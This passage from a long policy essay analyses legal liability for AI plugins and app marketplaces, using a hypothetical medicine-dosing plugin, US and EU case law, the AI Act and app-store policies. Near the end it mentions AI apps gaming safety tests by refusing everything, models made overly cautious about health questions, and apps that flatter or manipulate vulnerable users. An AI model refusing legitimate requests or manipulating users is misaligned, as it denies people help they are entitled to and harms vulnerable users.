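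Contracts also generally bind only the people who agree to them. If a user connects an email app and it leaks a colleague's salary, the colleague never agreed to the app's terms. Even a user who clicked "agree" may still be able to sue, because courts sometimes refuse to enforce consumer waivers, especially for physical injuries.

### One wrong dose

Suppose Rowan is a ChatGPT plugin for looking up medicines. A woman asks about her father's blood-pressure tablets, ChatGPT calls Rowan, and the reply gives double the safe dose. Her father takes it, collapses, and suffers $200,000 in losses. The small company that owns Rowan has $20,000 in assets.

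His claims under US law depend a lot on where the mistake happened:

| What went wrong | Claim against the builder | Claim against OpenAI for listing Rowan | Claim against OpenAI for its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan's server sent the wrong dose | Fairly strong, but there is only $20,000 to collect | Probably blocked by Section 230 | Difficult, unless the model should have spotted the error |
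| The server sent the right dose and the model misreported it | Weak | Weak | Plausible |
| The dose was right for most people, but nobody asked about his kidney disease | Possible, if Rowan should have warned him | Weak | Possible |

The father can't tell from the chat which of these happened. OpenAI holds the conversation and the builder holds the server's records, so he may have to sue both just to find out.

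He would most naturally sue the builder for negligence, which means showing that a reasonable builder would have checked the doses. He could also try product liability, which holds sellers responsible for defective products, often without proof of carelessness. But American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the publisher wasn't liable for the book's content. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different, so his product liability claim would depend a lot on whether a court thinks Rowan is more like a book or a faulty calculator.

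OpenAI also warns in its terms that its services aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment. The father never agreed to those terms, but OpenAI could still argue that his daughter ignored a clear warning.

People have already sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT itself. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 suit by the parents of a woman who died. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. No court has decided whether these allegations are true. If a plugin had supplied the advice, OpenAI could also have blamed the plugin's developer.

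OpenAI might also argue that it had no way of knowing about the danger. It did so in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument would be believable in Rowan's case, because OpenAI can't see most of a server's code. But if ignorance is a good defence, a platform has less reason to look for dangers. Courts can avoid this by asking what the platform should have known as well as what it did know.

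### Section 230 and the model's own words

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on a forum, the victim can sue the user but usually not the forum.

The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped create or develop. It therefore fits an app directory fairly well, since the builder writes the listing and the code, but it fits a chatbot's reply much less well, because the model composes the sentences.

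Some lawyers think the protection should extend to AI. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* draws on cases in which courts protected automated recommendations because the tools treated all content alike. A language model could also be a neutral tool in this sense, since the same software answers everyone and users decide what to ask.

A federal court in California was unconvinced by a version of this argument in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs had lost money to an investment scam and alleged that Meta's AI tools helped the scammers write their ads. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers who analysed the ruling, the court reasoned that scammers might ask for an ad promising huge returns and the tool might generate a fraudulent sales pitch of its own, in which case the words would be Meta's. The court let the case proceed, but it had only assumed the allegations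 were true, and its ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Bouck's reasoning suggests a rough way to divide responsibility for AI apps. If ChatGPT displays Rowan's dosing table exactly as the server sent it, OpenAI can say the information came from someone else. If the model summarises the table and changes a number, the mistake looks like OpenAI's own. A GPT is harder to classify because the builder writes the instructions and the model writes every reply. The builder could try to claim Section 230 protection for words that OpenAI's model wrote, while OpenAI could blame the builder's instructions.

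In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that no court had yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that courts have since become more reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI, at least when defendants ask for an early dismissal. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) observes that most plaintiffs also try to avoid the issue by attacking a system's design or its missing safeguards, which doesn't require treating the company as a publisher.

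A company without Section 230 protection can still win in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 in a suit over false statements by ChatGPT. Quinn Emanuel explains that OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors counted in its favour. The same reasoning could help builders, because a record of careful testing helps more when a court asks whether the builder was careless. But warnings cost much less than testing, so if courts give them too much weight, builders will mostly write warnings.

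Platforms in the western states also have to fight lawsuits for longer. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but isn't immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Meta therefore couldn't appeal straight away when a lower court rejected its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticised the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because services will face longer and costlier lawsuits. OpenAI can afford them, but the volunteers behind a small open registry might shut it down instead.

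### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the best-known chatbot case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the platform, including one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia named the company, its two founders and Google as defendants, but not the users who wrote the characters.

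In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed. It held that the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care, because the risks of such humanlike systems were foreseeable. It also allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, rather than the ideas the bot expressed, and let a claim continue against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The claim against Google matters to any provider whose model runs inside someone else's product.

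Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the bot's output, but Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, which quotes her, considers the output protected speech. That would defeat most injury claims unless the plaintiff could meet the very demanding test for incitement to violence.

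No higher court will rule on the question in this case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen it. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. Other judges can use the reasoning in the 2025 ruling, but they don't have to follow it.

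Still, the case probably got the attention of every company that runs character bots. The people who write the characters had little to learn from it, because the lawsuit, over a child's death, was settled without any of them having to pay.

### Casino apps and the price of a commission

Lawsuits over casino-style phone apps test whether a store is more exposed to liability when it processes the payments. Users buy virtual chips to play simulated slot machines but can never cash them out. One plaintiff estimated spending $220,000. The plaintiffs say the apps are illegal gambling, and that Apple, Google and Meta helped by processing the payments and keeping 30%.

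The trial court ruled in 2022 that Section 230 protected the stores when they promoted the apps or gave the makers business support, but not when they processed payments. In September 2025, it again ruled that Section 230 did not protect the stores when they processed payments. The Northern District of California's *In Re* (2025) compares the stores to PayPal and Stripe, which would have the same duty not to process illegal payments even though neither is a publisher.

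The stores objected that they would have to inspect every app to know which payments to refuse. The court answered that they could stop processing payments altogether and let app makers use outside firms. It acknowledged that this might cost each company millions or even billions of dollars in commissions.

Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs still lost most of their claims. Many state laws let gamblers recover losses only from a "winner", and the stores earn the same commission whether the player wins or loses. The court also dismissed the California claims because of that state's long-standing policy against hearing gambling disputes.

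The surviving claims are on appeal. Apple (2026) argues that a duty not to process these payments is really a duty not to distribute certain content for money. Google (2026) warns of sweeping liability for publishers if the ruling stands, and CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, argues that helping creators get paid is part of publishing their apps. By contrast, *In re*, from the privacy group EPIC, argues that Section 230 exists so that services don't have to police everything users post, and that these claims don't require them to. EPIC filed its latest brief in July 2026, and the Ninth Circuit doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

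If the ruling survives, it will give AI platforms a reason to avoid handling payments. OpenAI already sends most buyers to the builder's own website, so it would face little risk. The ruling applies most clearly when the sale itself is illegal. It would do little to help Rowan's victim even if Rowan charged a fee, because selling a medicine guide is legal.

App stores still do well in court when they are sued over which apps they list. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit that accused Google of advertising its Play Store as safe despite many crypto-scam apps. According to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, the judge found that Section 230 barred the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. Apple has asked a court to dismiss a similar suit, as reported in Law360's *Apple Wants Fake Crypto Wallet Apps Suit Tossed*.

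### When a marketplace counts as a seller

Amazon's marketplace has produced a different line of cases. Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a Hong Kong company that traded under another name. The battery exploded and burned her badly, and the seller never appeared in court. Amazon had stored the battery, taken her payment and shipped it in an Amazon box.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery that a third party sold on its site, just as a shop would be. The court also ruled that Section 230 didn't protect Amazon, because the buyer's claim was about Amazon's part in distributing the battery rather than the text of the listing. California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California appeals court applied similar reasoning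 to a hoverboard that the seller had shipped directly to the buyer.

Courts in other states have ruled differently. The Texas Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Amazon wasn't the seller of a remote control whose battery had injured a toddler, because Amazon had never owned the product. So whether Amazon is liable for the same purchase can depend on the state.

Rowan's victim could argue that OpenAI is more involved than Amazon was. OpenAI decides whether to list Rowan, its model determines when to call it, and its product delivers the answer. But OpenAI didn't sell Rowan or take a cut of a sale, and the father would first have to persuade the court that a plugin is a product. Bolger didn't face that problem because a battery is clearly a product.

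### California's AB 316 and SB 243

California passed two relevant laws in October 2025, and both took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to builders as well as platforms. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault. OpenAI and Rowan's builder could therefore still blame each other.

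In an August 2026 ruling that Techdirt's *negligence* discusses, the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of hacking. It found that a person, not an AI agent, does the accessing under the federal hacking law. It is hard to work out which person that is, particularly when a user gives the order, a model plans the steps and a builder's tool carries them out.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. Operators must make it clear that the bot isn't human if users could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

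SB 243 places its duties on whoever makes the companion platform available, which on a site like Character.AI is most naturally the company rather than each persona's author. That seems right, because an author can't see who is talking to the bot. It also reduces the problem with basing pay on engagement, because nobody gains an advantage by leaving out break reminders if the law makes every platform send them. The law exempts bots that are only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it doesn't cover most plugins.

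### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new directive replaces one from 1985. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An existing app can also come under the new rules if its maker changes it substantially after that date.

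Liability under the directive is strict, so a victim has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Builders can be liable for free apps as well as paid ones if they supply them as part of a commercial activity. The rules don't cover non-commercial open-source software and may not cover hobbyists.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover a leak in which the data stays intact, so the victims of the app in the earlier example would have to rely on privacy law.

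Rowan's victim has a physical injury, but he may face the same obstacle as the mushroom eaters. In a 2021 case under the old directive, a reader was injured after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's introduction still says that information isn't a product. A program that calculates the wrong dose looks defective, but a text file that contains the wrong dose may not be a product at all. A chatbot's answer is somewhere in between, and courts will have to decide how to treat it.

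The directive makes defects easier to prove. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that the product was defective. That would help someone who can't see what passed between ChatGPT and Rowan's server. Companies also can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, so OpenAI's "own risk" clause wouldn't protect it from such a claim.

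### When an online marketplace is liable in the EU

A marketplace isn't automatically liable for what it lists. The directive holds it liable only if all of the following are true:

1. It lets consumers make contracts with traders.
2. It presents the product, or otherwise enables the purchase, in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the product comes from the marketplace itself or from a trader under its control.
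3. The victim can't find a liable company in the EU, and asks the marketplace to name one.
4. The marketplace fails to do so within a month.

A free plugin from a hobbyist might not meet the first condition. ChatGPT could meet the second condition more easily than a normal web shop, because the plugin's answer appears inside a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI can try to avoid this by showing the builder's name clearly.

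OpenAI also verifies builders' identities, which should make it easier to name them. But it has to name someone in the EU, so a plugin from a hobbyist in Texas could leave OpenAI liable. If the builder is a company in Lyon with €500 in the bank, OpenAI can avoid liability by naming it. The rule therefore helps victims of anonymous or non-EU builders, but not victims of EU builders who can't pay.

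Another route to liability may be more important. A product's maker is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the component's integration. A victim could argue that ChatGPT is the product and Rowan is a component, since OpenAI reviews Rowan and its model controls when Rowan is used. OpenAI would reply that it only made the connection possible, and the directive's introduction says that this alone doesn't count as consent. This defence is weaker for a plugin that OpenAI suggests during a conversation than for a custom one that the user adds by hand.

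German judges have shown some willingness to treat AI text as the company's own. Techdirt's *liability* describes a Munich court's temporary injunction against Google, whose AI search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court held Google directly responsible because the summaries were its own content and not just search results. The case was about false statements, but a physical injury case would raise much the same question of whether the AI's words are the company's.

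### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act regulates safety in advance by giving companies duties that depend on their role. It punishes violations with fines but doesn't give victims compensation.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to document their models and give the companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

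A builder who offers an AI system under their own name can become a provider too. Builders of most small apps have light duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI. High-risk systems have to meet much stricter rules on risk management, data quality and human oversight. A builder can move into that category by changing the purpose of a general product. Someone who turns a general chatbot into a tool that decides which emergency patients to treat first takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, even if the app is only a page of instructions.

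The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. That year the EU agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A builder who makes a triage app in early 2027 will therefore face the new liability rules before the detailed safety rules. A plugin that only looks up doses may not be high-risk, although it could count as a medical device if its builder presents it as a tool for treatment decisions.

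This division seems sensible in principle, because the model provider knows the model and the builder knows how it is used. It works less well when neither knows enough. The builder can't inspect the model, and OpenAI doesn't let GPT builders see conversations, so they would have trouble doing the monitoring the Act requires.

### Should platforms pay for their builders' mistakes?

Liability is useful when the party that pays can also prevent the harm, as the economics discussed earlier suggested. In Rowan's case, this is an argument for holding the platform liable. The father has $200,000 in losses. The builder can pay a tenth of that, and OpenAI could easily pay the rest. Unlike the father, OpenAI can also remove Rowan, test it against a medical reference or stop the model from passing on implausible doses.

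Opponents reply that a platform facing damages for every app will list far fewer apps. It would probably keep Spotify and drop a retired nurse's useful guide to dementia care. EPIC supports the casino plaintiffs, but it accepts that too much liability can lead services to over-censor users, stop moderating or close. Because apps also contain speech, a rule that makes OpenAI pay for a mistaken health tip might lead it to remove correct but controversial tips too.

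Holding platforms responsible for the apps they review could also give them an incentive to review none, which is the approach the open MCP Registry takes. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to prevent this disincentive, because a 1995 New York ruling had treated an online service as a publisher after it tried to moderate its message boards.

A duty of reasonable care handles these objections better than strict liability for every listed app. A platform would owe damages if it ignored credible complaints, skipped cheap and obvious tests, or recommended a dangerous app to people it knew were vulnerable. It would owe nothing for a hidden flaw that a reasonable review would have missed. In Rowan's case, it would be fair to ask whether OpenAI compared the plugin's answers about common medicines with a standard reference, which might take a model a few minutes.

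This rule has its own weakness, because courts often judge care by what the rest of an industry does. A platform that does little can look reasonable if the others also do little, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently requires a security audit. Regulators could set a minimum, or courts could compare the cost of a test with the harm it would have prevented, as in the $1,000 example.

Strict liability makes more sense for the platform's own model. When the model misreads a correct dose, no builder could have prevented the error, and only the model provider can fix it. Holding the provider liable for these errors wouldn't discourage it from listing small builders' apps, because it wouldn't be liable for the builders' mistakes. But the provider could respond by making its model too cautious about health questions, which would most hurt people without easy access to a doctor.

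### Insurance, deposits and withheld payments

If platforms aren't going to pay, someone has to make sure that builders can.

Insurance is the obvious answer. Since 2021, Amazon has required sellers in the US to carry at least $1 million of liability cover once their sales pass $10,000 in a month. It also pays injury and property claims of up to $1,000 at no cost to the seller, and may pay larger ones if a seller ignores a valid claim. Small sellers can therefore start without insurance, and customers with small losses don't have to pursue the seller.

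An AI platform couldn't copy the sales threshold, because most AI apps have no sales. It could use the number of users instead, or ask for insurance only when an app can move files, send messages or give medical advice. But a popular free app would still have no income to pay the premium. The unpaid builder who claimed a million users would have been among the least able to buy cover, despite needing it more than almost anyone.

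Builders may also struggle to find a policy. Insurers have few past AI claims on which to base prices. In January 2026, the firm that writes much of the standard wording for US business insurance introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A builder could pay for an ordinary business policy and find that it excludes the harm the platform was worried about.

A platform could instead buy one insurance policy for its whole directory. It has the complaint records, scans servers for changes, and can remove an app that looks dangerous, so an insurer would have more information for judging the risk than if it covered a thousand hobbyists separately. The platform's premium would rise if it let careless builders in, giving it much the same incentive as liability but at a more predictable cost.

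A platform could instead require builders to post a deposit, which it would keep if the app caused serious harm. In the earlier example, the deposit would have to be $180,000 to make the security check worthwhile, which a builder with $20,000 could not post.

The numbers look much better if the builder loses the deposit for skipping the check. A $9,000 deposit is enough to make up the missing $900 if the platform inspects one app in ten each year, and $1,800 is enough if it inspects half. An honest builder gets the money back, so at 5% interest the real cost is $450 a year for the larger deposit and $90 for the smaller one. A deposit also works on builders who shield their savings behind a nearly empty company, because they have to pay it upfront. OpenAI already reserves the right in its developer terms to charge for submissions, so requiring a deposit wouldn't be a big change.

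But $1,800 is still a lot for a student with a free app, and it would compensate almost no one. Deposits are a way to enforce rules, and they would be excessive for a unit converter. A platform would also need an independent appeals process, since it would profit from deciding that builders had broken the rules.

Withholding payments is easier on builders, because they don't need savings to start. A platform could hold each month's earnings for three months and keep them if the builder turned out to be running a scam. For the character bot that earned $10,000 a year, the platform would be holding about $2,500 at any time. This should discourage fake usage and quick frauds, which are usually discovered within weeks. It would do less to discourage leaks, which victims may discover a year later or never.

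Withholding payments also only works if the platform pays builders. Poe does, so it could start immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic have no general payments to withhold, so for most of their builders, all they can take away is the listing.

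## Which mobile app store policies carry over

Apple and Google have run phone app stores since 2008 and have tried most of the tools that an AI marketplace might use on careless builders. OpenAI and Anthropic could copy those tools for their own directories. AI companies also have to follow the phone stores' rules, because many people use ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI through phone apps.

### Rules that already bind AI products

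Apple's *App Review Guidelines* cover software that an iPhone app offers but that isn't part of the code Apple inspects, including chatbots, plug-ins, and mini apps (small web-based programs that run inside a larger app). The app's developer is responsible for all of this software, and Apple can reject the whole app if any of it breaks the rules.

Read literally, this makes OpenAI responsible to Apple for every plugin available through ChatGPT on an iPhone. OpenAI's own terms make builders solely responsible for their apps, but Apple deals with OpenAI, not the builders.

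The host must filter objectionable material, let users report it, and give Apple an index of everything it offers. It must also get users' explicit consent "in each instance" before sharing data with an individual piece of software. ChatGPT's connection screen probably satisfies this rule if it requires consent once per plugin, but users would face far too many requests if it requires consent for every call.

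Hosted software also has to follow Apple's payment rules when it sells digital goods. This may be one reason OpenAI lets plugins sell only physical goods, on which Apple takes no commission, though that is a guess.

Since November 2025, Apple has also required phone apps to disclose when they share personal data with third-party AI and to get explicit permission first. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes repeated rejections under this rule. Apple told the developer that the app didn't explain what data it sent, identify the recipient or ask permission. So reviewers do enforce the rule, but they check what the app tells users, not what the AI company does with the data.

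Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy applies to apps built around a chatbot and to AI image and video generators. Developers must prevent banned output, such as content that facilitates child abuse, and must let users report offensive output without leaving the app. In summer 2026, Google added that its rules on user data also cover third-party AI integrations.

The reporting rule would work well in an AI marketplace. Users may notice faults that reviewers miss, and a button that sends the builder a single bad exchange, with the user's agreement, would show builders problems they currently can't see. The button wouldn't help with leaks or flattery, which users rarely report.

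Apple seems reluctant to use its full power against a large AI company. Apple World Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026) reports that Apple threatened to remove xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualised deepfakes but didn't. In June 2026 Apple set out a gentler process, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple asks the developer to remove the offending content and submit a plan for doing better, and reserves immediate removal for egregious or repeated cases.

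### Commissions and control of payments

Apple usually takes 15% to 30% of digital sales, according to TechSpot's *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court*. Outlook Respawn estimates that $1.3 trillion passed through apps in 2024, and that Apple could charge commission on $131 billion of it, or 10%. Apple also reviews apps that pay it no commission, so a store can review apps that earn it nothing if it has another source of money, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with subscriptions.

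Processing payments helps a store catch fraud. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company stopped 5.4 million stolen credit cards from being used in 2025. These are Apple's own figures, and they cover a narrow kind of harm. A payment system can't detect an app that leaks its users' files, for example.

A commission also takes money that a builder could spend on safety, so a discount with conditions is more promising. Under Apple's *Mini Apps Partner Program*, hosts keep 85% of sales in other companies' mini apps. In return, they must support Apple's age-range tool, label purchases clearly, and send Apple information when a customer asks for a refund. Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Tencent Agree to 15% Cut of WeChat Mini App Spending* (2025) reports that Tencent accepted the 15% rate for its messaging app WeChat and that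 Apple's typical rate is 30%.

An AI marketplace that charged 30% could offer builders the same discount for passing a security check. The discount would cover the $900 shortfall in the earlier example for any builder with at least $6,000 in yearly sales, but it wouldn't help builders of free apps. Apple also requires hosts to use its payment system, so its version isn't purely about safety.

Apple also charges most developers $99 a year, but the fee doesn't keep fraudsters out. Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns in 2025, although some may never have paid. At Apple's price, the twelve accounts linked to 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub would have cost the attackers $1,188, or about a dollar per skill. Hua and Spier's application fee works only alongside audits. A marketplace that lets each account publish hundreds of apps would also have to charge per app.

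### Review before release

Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22%. It cited privacy violations in 443,000 submissions and hidden or undocumented features in 22,000. A submission can be an update or a second attempt, so this doesn't mean Apple turned away 22% of apps. The figures also don't show how many harmful apps got through. Apple still publishes far more about its app review than OpenAI or Anthropic publishes about its directory.

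Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for changing after approval in order to commit fraud. An approved puzzle or calculator, for example, would turn into something else. This happened even though Apple reviews every new version of an app's code. The number of removals is the most relevant figure for AI marketplaces because the builder of an MCP server can change most of its code without submitting anything for review.

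Reviewing an app before release is most useful for the parts that stay fixed, such as the text of a skill or the identity of the builder. Most testing of a server, or of behaviour that varies by conversation, has to happen after release.

Automated review also makes mistakes. *Apple Uses AI to Block Billions in App Store Fraud* (OECD, 2026) reports that Apple's systems wrongly flagged legitimate developers. The OECD's summary is AI-generated and gives no number, and Apple doesn't mention wrongful rejections in its announcement.

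Apple's limits on who may offer certain apps would transfer to AI platforms more easily than its inspections. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (November 2025 edition) require drug dosage calculators to come from a drug manufacturer, hospital, university, health insurer, pharmacy or other approved entity, or to have approval from a medicines regulator. Apple says it needs to know someone will support the app long term. It also expects banking and healthcare apps to come from the company that provides the service, not from an individual developer.

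If Apple treated Rowan, the medicine plugin in the earlier example, as a dosage calculator, its builder would need a regulator's approval. This rule works even if no reviewer finds the wrong dose, because it selects builders who have expertise and usually assets. It would also exclude a careful pharmacist working alone. Excluding that pharmacist seems acceptable for dosage tools, but it wouldn't be for recipe planners.

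### Copycat and spam rules

Days after OpenAI released its video app Sora 2, imitations flooded the App Store. Apple removed them or made their developers restore the original names and icons, according to 9to5Mac. In November 2025, Apple added a rule against using another developer's icon, brand or product name without permission. iDrop News' *Apple's New App Store Rules Aim to Stamp Out Copycat Apps* points out that copycats are often updates to existing listings, which get less scrutiny than new apps.

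A rule about names would work well in AI marketplaces because software can check it at every update. It may be even more useful there than on a phone, because when someone tells ChatGPT to use a particular app, the model has to match the name to a listing, and the user may never see the icon or the builder's name.

In 2025 Apple rejected over 371,000 submissions for copying other apps, being spam or misleading users. The number of submissions is still growing, and Apple's Tim Cook said in June 2026 that developers were making well over 1,000 an hour, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines against apps that 'do not add value'*. That month Apple also tightened its spam rule so that it can remove existing apps of common kinds, such as flashlights and simple timers, if they "are not updated, improved, or do not attract customers".

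Removing abandoned apps helps safety because nobody is fixing their flaws, but it would be a mistake for an AI marketplace to remove apps for being unpopular, since an app may have two users a day because the model never suggests it. Instead, the platform could ask every builder once a year to confirm that they still maintain their app. The platform could also rerun its current tests on each app at that time.

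### Privacy labels

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect and why, and it displays the answers on each app's page. Google introduced a similar label in 2022. In both stores, developers fill in the labels themselves.

Many privacy labels are wrong. For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch, Wessels and colleagues put recognisable fake data on iPhones, opened 1,687 apps without touching anything further, and recorded what the apps sent. At least 276 of the apps (16%) sent data that their labels didn't declare. The true share is probably higher, because most apps collect more once someone starts using them. Mozilla's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. This is weaker evidence of false labels, because the policy could be wrong instead.

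An AI platform could produce more accurate labels because it sends the data itself. ChatGPT composes every call to a plugin, so OpenAI could record which kinds of information each plugin receives and write the label from that. OpenAI would have to check the contents of calls as well as the list of inputs, because a field called "notes" can contain anything. It would still have to trust the builder to say whether it sells the data.

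Few people read an app's privacy label before installing it, and someone whose model picks the app may never visit its page, but the model could read the label every time. In Wang's experiments, models avoided tools that asked for too much data when the request said the task needed none. A platform could let users state once, in their settings, that they don't want to share unnecessary data, and apply that preference to every choice of app. Privacy labels might then affect builders' sales more than they do on phones.

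### Age ratings

Developers answer a questionnaire about an app's content, and the store turns the answers into an age rating. Google's questionnaire does not cover advertisements, user agreements or privacy practices, according to Google's *Policy updates*. Apple has stricter rules for its Kids category and kept more than 5,000 apps out of it in 2025.

An age rating describes a product's content, which works reasonably well for a film or a puzzle game. But a character bot may help one child with fractions and start a sexual conversation with another, and its builder can answer every question on the rating questionnaire honestly without predicting that. The platform is in a better position to protect children because it can change how its model behaves for children's accounts.

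Apple similarly requires hosts to identify any software that exceeds their own age rating and to restrict access to it based on the user's verified or declared age. Google sometimes skips ratings and restricts a whole type of app. Since August 2026, anonymous and random chat apps have had to block minors, according to Google's *Preview* (2026). An AI marketplace could treat romantic companion bots the same way. This would be easier to enforce than judging each persona, but it would also block minors from some harmless ones.

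### Refunds

Apple lets customers request refunds through its "Report a Problem" tool. A builder who misled customers loses the sale when the store refunds them. Stores haven't always given refunds readily. In 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle a US government complaint about purchases children made without their parents' consent.

Refunds would suit Poe, where users pay for messages, but most ChatGPT plugins and Claude connectors sell nothing inside the chat. A refund also returns only what the user paid, so getting $5 back wouldn't have helped Rowan's victim, who lost $200,000.

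For apps that take actions, the nearest equivalent is an undo button. A platform could require plugins that delete files to keep deleted files recoverable for 30 days, and plugins that send messages to wait a minute before sending. Each time someone used the button, the platform would also learn that an action had probably gone wrong.

### A crash rate for safety

Google Play ties an app's visibility to a measure of its quality. Phones report crashes automatically if their owners agree to share data. If at least 1.09% of an app's daily users experience a crash while using it, Google may make the app harder to find. A separate limit of 8% applies to each phone model, and an app that exceeds it can become less visible on that model and get a warning on its page. Builders can see their own rates and know both limits in advance.

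Google said in 2017 that half of the one-star reviews it analysed mentioned stability. After it began ranking apps partly on quality, people used the better apps more and uninstalled them less. Google didn't publish the data, and the result shows that users benefited from the ranking, not that builders fixed their apps in response. But builders have an obvious reason to fix a known fault if doing so will recover lost traffic.

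Crashes are convenient to measure because they are frequent, a phone can detect them, and they are usually the builder's fault. Serious harm is too rare to measure this way, so a safety score would need something that happens more often:

| Possible measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in test conversations run by the platform | Builders don't choose the questions | Tests don't show what a server does with data |
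| User reports per 1,000 conversations | Covers real use | Rivals can file false reports, and flattered users don't complain |
| Actions that users undo | Easy to count | People also change their minds |
| Unnecessary personal data in calls | The platform can see it | Someone has to decide what is necessary |
| Days taken to fix a confirmed flaw | Rewards maintenance | Most small apps have no record |

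Test conversations look like the best replacement. OpenAI could have a model ask Rowan 300 questions a month from ordinary accounts and compare the doses it gives with a standard reference. If Rowan got one answer in 200 wrong, the tests would have a 78% chance of catching an error in the first month and a 95% chance within two months. At two cents a conversation, this would cost $6 a month.

The platform would also need to know whether the builder or the model was at fault for a failure. It could check by asking each question again with the plugin switched off. If ChatGPT gives the same dangerous answer on its own, the fault lies with OpenAI's model and shouldn't count against the builder. If every medical plugin gets worse on the day OpenAI changes models, the builders probably aren't to blame either.

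Google's separate limit for each phone model is also worth copying. Suppose 2% of an app's users are vulnerable and the app manipulates half of them. Its overall failure rate is 1%, which would pass a limit of 1.09%. A platform would catch the problem only by testing separately with simulated users from each higher-risk group, such as teenagers and people in crisis.

Builders would try to game the score. The easiest way to pass a safety test is to refuse everything, so the tests should include ordinary requests and count needless refusals as failures. The platform would also have to keep changing the questions, or builders would fix their apps only for the questions they knew about.

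With those precautions, the incentive could be strong. If each new user is worth $5, losing first place for one month would cost the top-ranked email app in the earlier example $2,000, twice the price of the security check. The incentive is much weaker for an app that nobody finds anyway, and a fixed limit gives a builder no reason to improve beyond it.

### "Nudify" apps in both stores

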